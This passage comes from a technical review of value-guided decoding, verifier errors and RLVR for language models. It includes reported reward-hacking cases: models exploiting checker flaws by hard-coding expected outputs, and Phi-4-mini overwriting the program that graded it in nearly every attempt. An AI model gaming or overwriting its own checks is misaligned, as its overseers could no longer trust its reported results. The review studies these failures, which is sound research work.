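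AlphaProof's search combines this score with the network's probability for each tactic and a bonus for tactics it has seldom tried. It can work with the score because it does not use it as an exact steering weight. When a proof splits into several goals, the search starts with the one that seems hardest, since work on the others is useless if any goal is impossible. A single search continues until Lean accepts a proof or a disproof, or until the budget runs out, and it can return to any earlier state.

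AlphaProof's training data excludes failed attempts, so the value network learns to predict the length of proofs the search has found, not the probability that a state has a proof. It predicts a number of steps even for a state that cannot be proved. The reward distinguishes successful proofs by length, but a problem the search never solves contributes nothing to training, as with 0/1 labels.

*Aristotle* (2025), a report by the company Harmonic on its Lean prover, describes a value function trained on proven states and on nearby states that the search disproved or could not prove after significant effort. The search can also try to prove the negation of an individual goal, and it abandons that branch if it succeeds.

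When AlphaProof cannot solve a problem by search alone, Hubert and colleagues generate hundreds of thousands of variants of it, some of them simpler, and train the network on these. The prover can solve some of the variants, so it has successful proofs to learn from even when every attempt at the original fails. The table shows the percentage of past problems solved from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Computation is per problem, on Google's TPU chips.

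| Method and computation | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Increasing the search budget 360-fold adds 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. The checker ensures that every extra proof is correct, but hard proofs still take a lot of search to find. The tactic generator and the value function improved together during training, so these figures don't show how much the value function contributed.

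### Provers with and without a value model

NanoProof, released with its training data and code, follows the same design on a much smaller scale. Its critic predicts the depth of the remaining proof. It solved 50.8% of the competition problems in MiniF2F-Test within 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation.

BFS-Prover solved 72.95% of the same benchmark without a learned critic, using best-first search, which always extends the partial proof with the highest score. This doesn't show that critics are useless, because BFS-Prover builds on a large pretrained language model, while Kripner and Straka trained a small one from scratch. BFS-Prover's developers argue that, with such a strong policy and no critic, simple best-first search can do better than the more elaborate tree search. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether this also holds when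 a trained critic guides the search and the prover can work on separate goals independently.

The strongest recent provers include systems of both kinds. Seed-Prover, which generates proofs as text and relies heavily on Lean's feedback, solved 99.6% of MiniF2F-Test. Aristotle, which has a value function, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two newer agents, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. These systems differ in their language models, training and computation, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of a value model.

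A method can also grade rewards only among successful proofs. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) gives every failed proof the same reward and adds further terms for accepted ones, including one for how many open goals each tactic closes. A nearly correct proof therefore gets no partial credit, unlike a program that passes nine out of ten tests.

### When checking is nearly free

With a complete checker, the alternative to guidance is to sample until an answer passes, which takes 1/p attempts on average. If a guided attempt costs c times as much and succeeds with probability q, guidance saves computation only if

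q/p > c

In the egg problem, p is 0.56, so even perfect guidance can raise the success rate by a factor of at most 1.79. A value model that doubles the compute per attempt would therefore be a waste. If p is 0.001, a value model that doubles the compute per attempt and raises the success rate to 1% reduces the expected compute for one success from 1,000 unguided attempts to the equivalent of 200.

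Value guidance can save the most search on long proofs, as in the earlier example with 20 yes-or-no choices. Lean may accept every tactic on a path that never leads to a proof, so step-by-step checking alone can leave a very large number of paths to search. Even an imperfect value model can change which branches the search tries first. A mistake in that order wastes time but cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof.

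Checking also takes time and compute. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score proposed reasoning steps for Lean in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*. They intend it to rank candidates before computationally intensive verification, not to replace the proof checker. A value model could do the same for changes to a large software repository, where running the full test suite may take minutes. The benchmarks in *ReST-RL* are much smaller programming tasks, so they do not show whether a value model can predict success when a change spans many files.

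## What a correctness check gets wrong or leaves out

Lean cannot accept an invalid proof of a formal statement, but the statement itself may be a poor translation of the original problem. A checker that compares answers may reject a correct one because of how it is written, and a test suite with too few cases may pass a wrong program. A value model trained on these verdicts predicts whether the checker will accept an answer, which can differ from whether it is correct. Even an accurate verdict covers only correctness, and users may also care about clarity, safety or tone.

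### Errors in both directions

A *false negative* is a right answer that the checker rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example where the correct probability is 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but an exact-match checker rejected it because it wasn't written as a fraction. A difference in spacing can also cause a false negative, as in a case from *TinyV* (2025) where the reference answer was "f(x) = 2 x" and the model wrote "f(x)=2x".

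A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, such as the program that always returns 19. A right answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as a false positive only if the reasoning matters as well as the answer. For example, a solution to the egg problem might add 6, 4, 5 and another 4 to get 19.

Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that they reject more than 40% of correct answers when the answers are less structured.

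Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and a full stop or line break at the end caused many of the rejections. One checker also accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of one in 10,000. Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the figures are not error rates on real output.

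Language models acting as judges accept more wrong answers than rule-based checkers do. On 500 MATH problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* counted 168 false positives and 81 false negatives for a language-model judge, compared with 0 false positives and 52 false negatives for a rule-based checker.

Test suites pass some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, pass 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejects, although only about half of these programs were wrong on inspection. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software, an attacker allowed several attempts found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks.

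Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks found that at least 59.4% had tests that do this, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI selected tasks that models often failed.

### What the value model learns

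Suppose the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones. From a prefix with success probability p, it accepts a rollout with probability

(1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

Suppose a checker rejects a fraction m of correct answers and accepts a fraction f of wrong ones. If completions of a prefix are correct with probability p, they pass the check with probability f + (1 − m − f)p, and a value model trained on the checker's verdicts learns to predict this number instead of p. In GRPO, subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant f, so these errors only multiply the training signal by 1 − m − f, as Gupta and Joshi explain. Guided decoding doesn't remove f, because strong steering depends on ratios between values. For example, if f is 5% and m is 0, two prefixes with success probabilities of 0.1% and 1% get learned values of 0.051 and 0.060.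 The second prefix is ten times as likely to succeed, but its learned value is only 17% higher.

Rejecting right answers does much less harm when the rejection rate, m, is the same for every prefix. If the checker never accepts wrong answers but rejects 10% of right ones, every value falls by 10% and the ratios between values stay the same. If m varies between prefixes, it can change their ranking. Suppose one solution method succeeds 80% of the time but often ends in a decimal, so the checker rejects 60% of its right answers. Its learned value is 0.32. Another method succeeds only 50% of the time but always gives fractions, which the checker accepts. Its value is 0.50, so steering favours the worse method.

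False positives matter most on hard problems. With a p of 1% and an f of 5%, as in the earlier example of visible tests, only 17% of accepted answers are right, and exact steering keeps that proportion:

| η | Right | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 27% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 83% | under 0.1% |

At η = 0.1, almost all answers would pass the checker, while only 17% would be correct. That is up from 1% before steering, but steering further toward the checker's verdicts cannot raise the true accuracy above 17%.

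Sampling until the checker accepts an answer has the same ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a procedure that draws N answers and returns a random accepted one. With these values of p and f, eight samples give a success rate of 6.5%, close to the 7.7% with a perfect checker. A hundred samples give 17%, compared with 63% with a perfect checker.

If f and m are known, one can solve the formula for p, but when p is small, a small error in f changes the result a lot. With an acceptance rate of 5.95%, an f of 5% gives p = 1%, an f of 4% gives p = 2%, and an f of 6% gives a negative probability. Using a better checker is safer than correcting the estimate this way, and a developer who has stored the rollouts can relabel them without generating new text.

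### Random errors and errors that a model can exploit

A value model can average out random checker errors. Suppose the checker accepts each wrong answer with 5% probability, regardless of its content. A well-trained value model then gives finished wrong answers a value of 0.05 and right ones a value of 1. It ranks prefixes correctly, so always choosing the prefix with the highest value still leads to a right answer. But if the checker always accepts one kind of wrong answer, the model learns to give such answers a value of 1. More data from the same checker makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

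Results from RLVR also show that some checker errors do much more harm than others. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. In a separate experiment on arithmetic tasks, the checker also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". First-attempt accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker.

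Models don't exploit every flaw in a correctness check. In another study in the survey, the thin MBPP tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and false positives did not increase over 800 training steps.

These experiments changed the model's weights. A frozen reference policy can't learn a new trick, but strong steering can make a rare one common. If 0.1% of a policy's answers use a trick that the checker always accepts, and there are no other false positives, the trick's share after strong steering is

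0.001 / (0.001 + p)

That is 0.2% when p is 0.5, but 50% when p is 0.001. If programs that hard-code the expected outputs passed the tests on many training problems, the value model may also give high values to the opening lines of such programs on a new problem, even if the programs would fail that problem's hidden tests.

Once a model has learned to exploit its grader, it is difficult to correct at generation time. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small language model, could overwrite the program that graded it, and did so in 99.9% of attempts. Penalising the internal pattern associated with this behaviour during training reduced the rate to 24.9%, while suppressing it only during generation reduced the rate to 72.3%.

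### Compared with over-optimising a reward model

With a reward model, stronger steering can first improve the answers and then make them worse, which is called over-optimisation. This happens because a reward model can score a wrong answer higher than any right one. A checker's highest score is 1, so a wrong answer it accepts can only tie with the right answers it accepts.

Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers are right and 1% are wrong answers that the scorer overrates. A reward model gives right answers a score of 2, overrated ones 3 and the rest 0. A checker gives a 1 to both the right and the overrated answers, and a 0 to the rest. Exact steering then produces these shares of right answers:

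| η | Reward model | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 95% |

Accuracy levels off at 20/21 with the checker, but with the reward model it peaks and then collapses, which makes the choice of η critical. An inaccurate value model can cause the same collapse even with a perfect checker.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, propose measuring how far a flawed score deserves trust. They give each answer a probability proportional to

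π₀(y)^α · exp(w · r(y))

where w plays the role of 1/η. An α above 1 makes the reference policy's likely answers even more likely. Setting w to 0 ignores the score, and a negative w favours answers with low scores. The method samples answers to a small set of questions with known solutions, then adjusts α and w to maximise the expected share of right answers.

They tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with pictures, using a simulated reward model that favoured a wrong answer at a chosen rate. They set the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. Following the reward alone was as accurate as the reward. When the weight w could not be negative, the accuracy of the calibrated combination fell to roughly that of the reference model as the reward got worse. When negative weights were allowed, accuracy rose again once the reward was right less than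 about 40% of the time, because a reward that is usually wrong helps rule answers out.

The same method can combine several scores. On GSM8K, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino chose among up to 200 answers using the probabilities that four small language models assigned to each answer. When Qwen2-1.5B generated the answers, average accuracy was 44.1% without selection, 63.2% with the best of the simpler selection rules and 66.0% with calibrated weights. When Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, generated them, calibrated weights did no better than the simpler rules (84.3% against 84.5%).

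These experiments score finished answers rather than prefixes, and they apply one set of weights to every question. The method could still help to choose η for a value model, but it needs trustworthy verdicts on the calibration questions. If the flawed checker supplies them, calibration will favour the wrong answers that checker accepts. Checking 200 problems by hand or with much larger test suites is more practical than checking a whole training set that way.

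### Right answers that don't depend on the reasoning

A checker that looks only at the final answer gives no direct reward for sound reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happens to the reasoning during RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems with automatic checkers, and used two measures:

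- *Causal importance* is how much the probability of the model's final answer changes when the reasoning is cut short, averaged over all the places where one could cut it.
- *Sufficiency* is whether another language model, given the reasoning with the answer removed, reaches the same answer with and without seeing the question.

Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Yu and colleagues found two remedies: training the model a little on good worked solutions before RLVR, or adding both measures to the reward. Adding them to the reward improved the reasoning and gave the same accuracy as RLVR.

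Guidance can also do less if the answer is already settled, because p then stays almost the same throughout the reasoning and gives a value model little basis for ranking continuations. Guidance could still raise accuracy by steering the final answer, but it would not make the reasoning more informative.

### Adding a score for what the check leaves out

Correctness can be combined with a graded score g for clarity, safety or tone. Let c(y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy may write only right answers and should maximise E[g] − η · KL, the target gives each answer a probability proportional to

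π₀(y) · c(y) · exp(g(y)/η)

This target is the filtered model with its higher-scoring answers made more likely. In the egg problem, a reward model scored the full solution 3.1, the bare "19" 0.8 and the friendly but wrong answer 2.6. If the three answers are equally likely under the reference policy and η is 1, their probabilities under the target are 91%, 9% and 0%. Adding the checker's 1 or 0 to the reward-model score instead would raise the wrong answer to 17% and lower the bare "19" to 8%.

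The exact steering weight of a prefix s is the average of c · exp(g/η) over its rollouts, which equals

p(s) · E[exp(g/η) | s, right answer]

The second factor averages over right answers only. A value model trained on the scores of all rollouts estimates a different average, and multiplying it by p can favour the wrong prefix. In this example η is 0.5, and half of the rollouts from each prefix are right:

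| Prefix | Score if right | Score if wrong | Product of separate values | Exact weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.36 |

If the two prefixes are equally likely under the reference policy, the product chooses A 69% of the time, but the exact rule chooses it only 27% of the time. A's high average score comes entirely from wrong answers, which the target excludes. The product is exact if the score and correctness are independent among the completions of each prefix. Otherwise, one can train the second value model only on rollouts the checker accepted, but this leaves little data for hard problems, where few rollouts pass.

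### Separate value models for separate goals

*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a small value model for each objective. At every token, it takes the 15 most probable candidates, adds up each candidate's values across the objectives using weights the user chooses, and multiplies the candidate's probability by the exponential of the scaled sum. Users can therefore change the balance between objectives without retraining.

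Adding scores in this way is exact for finished answers, but for prefixes it has the same weakness as the product above. The best completions for one objective may be the worst for another, and two separate values cannot show whether they are.

The experiments steer a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on assistant dialogue and summaries. All five objectives are reward-model scores, so the experiments do not test combining such scores with a correctness check. The table compares guidance for a single objective with PPO training for that objective.

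| Objective | Reward, MAVIS | Reward, PPO | KL, MAVIS | KL, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.11 | 2.10 | 33.2 | 17.8 |
| Harmlessness | 2.43 | 2.46 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Humour | 2.36 | 2.36 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Summary quality | 1.61 | 1.59 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Faithfulness of summaries | −0.52 | −0.54 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The rewards are nearly equal, but guidance for helpfulness needed almost twice the divergence. It also took four rounds of value training, while the summary objectives needed one. When Carleton and colleagues combined two dialogue objectives, MAVIS matched or exceeded models trained with PPO for each balance. The results cover only 100 test prompts per dataset.

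### Accuracy and engagement in mathematics

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a correctness check. Its method samples several candidates for the next reasoning step and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. The "accuracy value" scorer learns from a rating of the current step plus a discounted 0/1 reward for the final answer. The engagement scorer learns from a language-model judge calibrated on human ratings, and a step counts as engaging if most of its completions pass the judge's check.

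They also trained the policy itself on preferences for both goals, with a separate output layer for each. The table shows results in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH.

| Policy and guidance | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unguided | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| Original, guided by accuracy value | 79.9 | 45.5 |
| Original, guided by engagement | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| Trained for both, unguided | 72.5 | 87.3 |
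| Trained for both, guided by accuracy value | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Trained for both, guided by engagement | 72.1 | 90.6 |

Guiding the original policy toward accuracy raised accuracy by 11.4 points and lowered engagement by 5.8 points. In a separate test on programming tutorials, using an accuracy scorer raised accuracy from 64.0% to 71.3% and lowered engagement from 33.8% to 26.6%. Guidance toward correctness can therefore make answers worse in ways that the checker does not measure.

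Shen and colleagues conclude that guidance during generation works best for goals that a program can check, while training works better for subjective ones. The table fits this pattern, but the comparison does not give each method the same amount of computation. In their timing test, guided decoding took about four times as long as random sampling, and they do not report whether majority voting with as much computation as guided decoding would have raised accuracy as much.

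The best balance in the table comes from training for both goals and then guiding toward accuracy. In theory, working in these two stages also avoids the problem with multiplying separate values. If training produces a policy proportional to π₀(y) · exp(g(y)/η), steering that policy by its own success probability gives exactly the combined target, in the limit of strong steering. In the two-prefix example, training would make A's high-scoring wrong answers more common, so A's success probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.12, while B's would rise to 0.73. The value model must learn from the new policy's rollouts, because the original policy's rollouts would still put both probabilities at 0.5.

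## Value guidance compared with plain sampling and reinforcement learning

To judge a gain from guided decoding, we need to know what the same computation would have achieved without guidance. A user could instead take a single answer, sample many answers and choose among them, keep sampling until a checker accepts one, or train the policy's weights with RLVR.

### When each alternative is available

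| Method | What it needs | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Only the reference policy | 1 |
| Majority voting | Final answers that a program can compare | N |
| Best-of-N | A value model or another scorer | N |
| Sampling until accepted | A checker that works on new questions | 1/p on average |
| RLVR | Access to the weights, and training problems with a checker | 1 |

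For a competition problem with a numerical answer, the main alternative to value guidance is voting. For proofs and most programs, it is best-of-N or, with a complete checker such as Lean, sampling until a proof passes. RLVR is not an option for someone who can only use a model through a company's API.

RLVR and guided decoding can have the same objective. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) states the training objective as expected reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the J(π) that guided decoding tries to maximise. If both methods solved it exactly, they would produce the same distribution of answers. RLVR needs extra compute only during training, while guided decoding needs it to train the value model and again for every answer.

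### The full price of a value model

Suppose generating an answer costs G, scoring it costs V, and training the value model costs T. If a user asks Q questions and samples N answers to each, guidance costs N(G + V) + T/Q per question. For the same computation, plain sampling could generate

N(1 + V/G) + T/(QG)

answers to each question.

Wang and colleagues give enough detail to estimate T and V for Value-Guided Search. Their value model has 1.5 billion parameters and processed about 180 billion tokens in training. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, T is about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, enough to generate 33 million full-length answers with the 1.5B generator. V is about equal to G for that generator because the value model has to read every token.

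To compare the methods fairly, 256 guided answers per question should therefore be set against about 545 plain answers if there are a million questions, or about 3,800 if there are only 10,000. These figures leave out the generation of the training data but, as before, overstate the time that scoring takes.

The correction may not change the comparison with majority voting much, because further votes rarely change the result once a sample is large enough to show which answer is most common. The correction matters more in comparisons with methods that keep improving with more computation.

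### What else the computation could buy

The next table compares several ways of answering the four sets of competition problems that Wang and colleagues used. The last column shows how much generation each one requires, measured in full-length answers from the 1.5B model.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, one answer | 19.4 | 1 |
| 1.5B model, majority vote | 39.7 | 256 |
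| 1.5B model, block search | 45.7 | 256 |
| 7B model, one answer | 38.2 | 4.7 |
| 14B model, one answer | 49.8 | 9.3 |
| 1.5B model, at least one of 256 answers right | 63.9 | 256 |

When it generates a single answer, the 14B model is more accurate than the guided 1.5B model and uses about 1/27 as much computation. Guiding the small model makes sense mainly when there isn't enough memory for the larger one.

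If the procedure could use a checker to test each answer during generation and stop at the first correct one, it would solve 63.9% of the problems within 256 attempts (last row). Value guidance closes about a quarter of the gap between majority voting and this figure. Wang and colleagues suggest that closing the rest may take a larger value model and more training data.

### Why RLVR dropped its value models

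PPO uses a value model to decide which parts of an answer deserve credit. Each token's *advantage* is the change in the estimated success probability after it is added. In the egg problem, p is 0.56 before the first number. Writing "24" raises it to 0.9, an advantage of 0.34, while writing "10" lowers it to 0.05, an advantage of −0.51. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

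GRPO doesn't use these estimates. If five of eight answers to a problem are right, the average reward is 0.625, so every token in a right answer gets a credit of 0.375 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.625, before GRPO rescales them. Within the same right answer, the decisive "24" gets no more credit than each token in "Tom starts with". Over many answers, "24" should still get more credit on average, because it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

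In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain that developers dropped the value model because it can be slow, memory-intensive and inaccurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a seven-billion-parameter value model and its optimiser at 112 GB, which doubles PPO's memory requirement when the policy is the same size.

They also measured the value model's error. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on the MATH problems, ran 256 rollouts from each reasoning step, and treated the average result as the true p. A small share of the value model's estimates were within 0.05 of this average early in training, rising to 65% later. In a second test, they sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the value model scored the best one highest. It did little better than chance for most of training.

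Explained variance, a common measure of fit, had not revealed this. The value models explained 70% to 90% of the variance in their targets, which normally indicates good training. But a value model can score highly on this measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and each candidate step moves p up or down by 0.02. A value model that based its predictions only on the problem's difficulty would explain over 99% of the variance in p, yet it could not rank the candidate steps.

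Guided decoding depends on this ranking, so the five-step test is more relevant to it than overall accuracy. But the result does not carry over directly, because PPO's value model has to keep up with a changing policy, while the value models in Q♯ and Value-Guided Search learn from many rollouts of a fixed policy. The correlation between scores and outcomes was also weak in APIVIS, which guides a changing policy with a frozen value model.

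### Replacing the value model with rollouts

Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, changes only how PPO estimates p, by running nine rollouts from every reasoning step. On the five-step test, these estimates identified the best step far more reliably than the value model did. VinePPO also reached higher final accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both GSM8K and MATH.

Each round of VinePPO training took up to twice as long as a round of PPO for the 7B model and up to five times as long for a 1.1B model. But better estimates of p reduced the number of rounds needed, so VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the larger model and a third for the smaller.

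This calculation would change for long reasoning, because a ten-step solution needs about 90 extra completions, while a 300-step trace would need about 2,700, many of them thousands of tokens long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, adds that the estimates are unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced them. Feeding a prefix back into the model may not exactly reproduce the state it originally continued from.

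### Value models for long reasoning

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures on long reasoning to two problems with the value model. One is that the value model's starting point does not match the policy whose success it has to predict. The paper proposes training the value model on the initial policy before reinforcement learning begins, much as guided decoding trains a value model for a frozen policy.

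The other problem is that the reward signal fades before it reaches the early tokens. PPO usually combines the final reward with the value model's own predictions for later tokens, in a mixture controlled by a setting called λ. The direct weight of the final reward shrinks by a factor of λ for each token between it and the token being credited. At λ = 0.95, a token 200 positions before the end gets a weight of about 0.004%, so its credit depends almost entirely on the value model's estimates. The paper's method, VC-PPO, calculates this mixture separately for the value model and the policy. It did significantly better than ordinary PPO on competition mathematics, programming and science questions.

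Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 report as evidence that general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps and that process reward models have had limited success on long traces. A value model trained on final outcomes doesn't need such steps, so this objection doesn't apply to it. The negative results for Value-Guided Search are more relevant. It lost to majority voting on AIME 2025 with the 14B generator and gained nothing when best-of-N picked the final answer.

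### Training a model to score its own answers

Sareen and colleagues' method, RL^V, restores part of the function that RLVR lost when it dropped the value model. It uses the answers that RLVR already generates and grades to train the same network both to solve problems and to output "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. At generation time, the probability of "Yes" serves as a score for best-of-N or weighted voting. Because RL^V scores only finished solutions, it can help choose among them but doesn't guide the model while it is writing them.

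RL^V reportedly matches the accuracy of ordinary RLVR with 8 to 32 times less computation at generation time. Both use weighted voting, but the ordinary model was not trained to judge solutions. When RL^V training gave verification little weight, the model's judgements were right about 50% of the time on a balanced set, no better than guessing. The ordinary model's weighted voting is therefore probably close to majority voting.

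The large multiple also partly reflects how slowly accuracy rises at large budgets, where a small lead in accuracy can correspond to a very large difference in the number of samples. With 512 answers each, RL^V was only 4% more accurate on MATH-500.

Learning to judge solutions can make the policy worse at solving problems. With GRPO, giving verification more weight raised judging accuracy from about 50% to 80% but lowered single-answer accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With another algorithm, which compares each answer with the average of the others, the policy solved the most problems at an intermediate weight. A separate verifier trained on the same data judged solutions about as accurately, so the main advantage of using one model for both tasks is that it takes less memory.

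Sareen and colleagues also trained a model with PPO and used its value model to score finished answers. This worked, but less well than RL^V. Averaging the values over the whole solution gave better results than using the value at the last token, even though the last value draws on the most information. An exact value at the last token would equal the checker's 0 or 1, so the advantage of averaging is another sign of error in the value model's estimates.

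RLVR training took only three hours on four GPUs in these experiments. The model trained with RL^V answered correctly on the first attempt 58.6% of the time, up from 34.1% before training. Using the trained model's scores to choose among many answers from the untrained model brought the untrained model close to the trained one. With many samples, good selection can therefore make up for much of the missing training, but it doesn't help a user who generates only one answer.

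### What random continuations reveal

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, base an RLVR method called ROVER on an unusual value. They define a token's value as the chance of a right answer if every later token were drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. They prove that always choosing the token with the highest value leads to a right answer whenever one is possible:

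1. A token's value is above 0 exactly when at least one right answer can follow it.
2. After such a token, at least one next token also has a value above 0, so the procedure can always continue towards a right answer.

This is close to the earlier proof about always taking the highest p. It also requires 0/1 rewards and may fail when a model calls outside tools, because their results can vary.

The proof works for any policy that gives every token a positive probability, not only the uniform one. For language models, the uniform policy's values are too small to measure. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, random selection produces a particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰³ attempts. These values would also favour very short answers. In the egg problem, the best first token would be "19", because random text is much more likely to end right after it than to complete a worked solution.

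The practical algorithm therefore works differently:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each problem, and the checker marks them.
2. The program subtracts the group's average from each mark and assigns the result to every token of the answer, much as GRPO does.
3. It defines a token's value as the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, multiplied by a constant, so it needs no separate value model.
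4. Training moves each value towards the result from step 2 plus the average value of all possible next tokens.

The average in step 4 is all that remains of the random policy. It lowers the target when training concentrates probability on a few tokens. When He and colleagues removed the average, the answers became far less varied and accuracy over repeated attempts fell sharply.

The table gives average single-answer accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks and one set of science questions. DAPO and REINFORCE++ are two other RLVR algorithms that don't use a value model.

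| Training method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 28.8 |
| PPO | 32.9 | 38.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 33.5 | 40.6 |
| GRPO | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| DAPO | 34.8 | 41.1 |
| ROVER | 36.5 | 48.4 |

ROVER leads by 7.3 points on the larger model but by only 1.2 on the smaller. Its lead is bigger over many attempts: on three sets of competition problems, the share that the 8B model solved at least once in 256 attempts was 16.8 points higher with ROVER than with the best alternative. These results support the practical algorithm, but the proof does not explain them, because the algorithm learns from the policy's own answers rather than random text.

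PPO, the only method in the table with a separate value model, gave the smallest improvement on both models. This fits the low value-model accuracy that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured, but PPO also differs from the other methods in other ways.

### Guiding a policy that RLVR has already trained

If RLVR reached the exact optimum of its objective, guidance would usually add little. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5B DeepSeek model further with PPO, using a KL penalty of only 0.0001 per nat. With that penalty, the exact optimum would multiply the odds of success by e^10,000 and solve practically every problem that the original model had any real chance of solving.

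The trained model was far from this, and guiding it with block search was still more accurate than both majority and weighted voting, even though the value model had learned from the original model's rollouts. In programming, the value model in *ReST-RL* also improved a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, though mostly by scoring finished programs.

RLVR can also reduce the variety that search depends on. Wang and colleagues found that with 32 attempts per problem, the original model solved more of the AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025 problems at least once than the PPO-trained model did. They suggest that the trained model's answers had become less varied. If all the candidate blocks follow the same mistaken approach, selecting among them won't help, even with an exact value model. A user with a checker and enough compute for many attempts may therefore do better with the original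 model.

The experiments in this section used models released in 2025 or earlier, and the guided models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether guidance still helps 2026 models.

Wang and colleagues consider it practical to retrain the value model as generators improve, but collecting the rollouts for training takes more computation when the generator is larger. They estimate that an answer from the full DeepSeek-R1 takes about 25 times as much computation as one of the same length from the 1.5B model.
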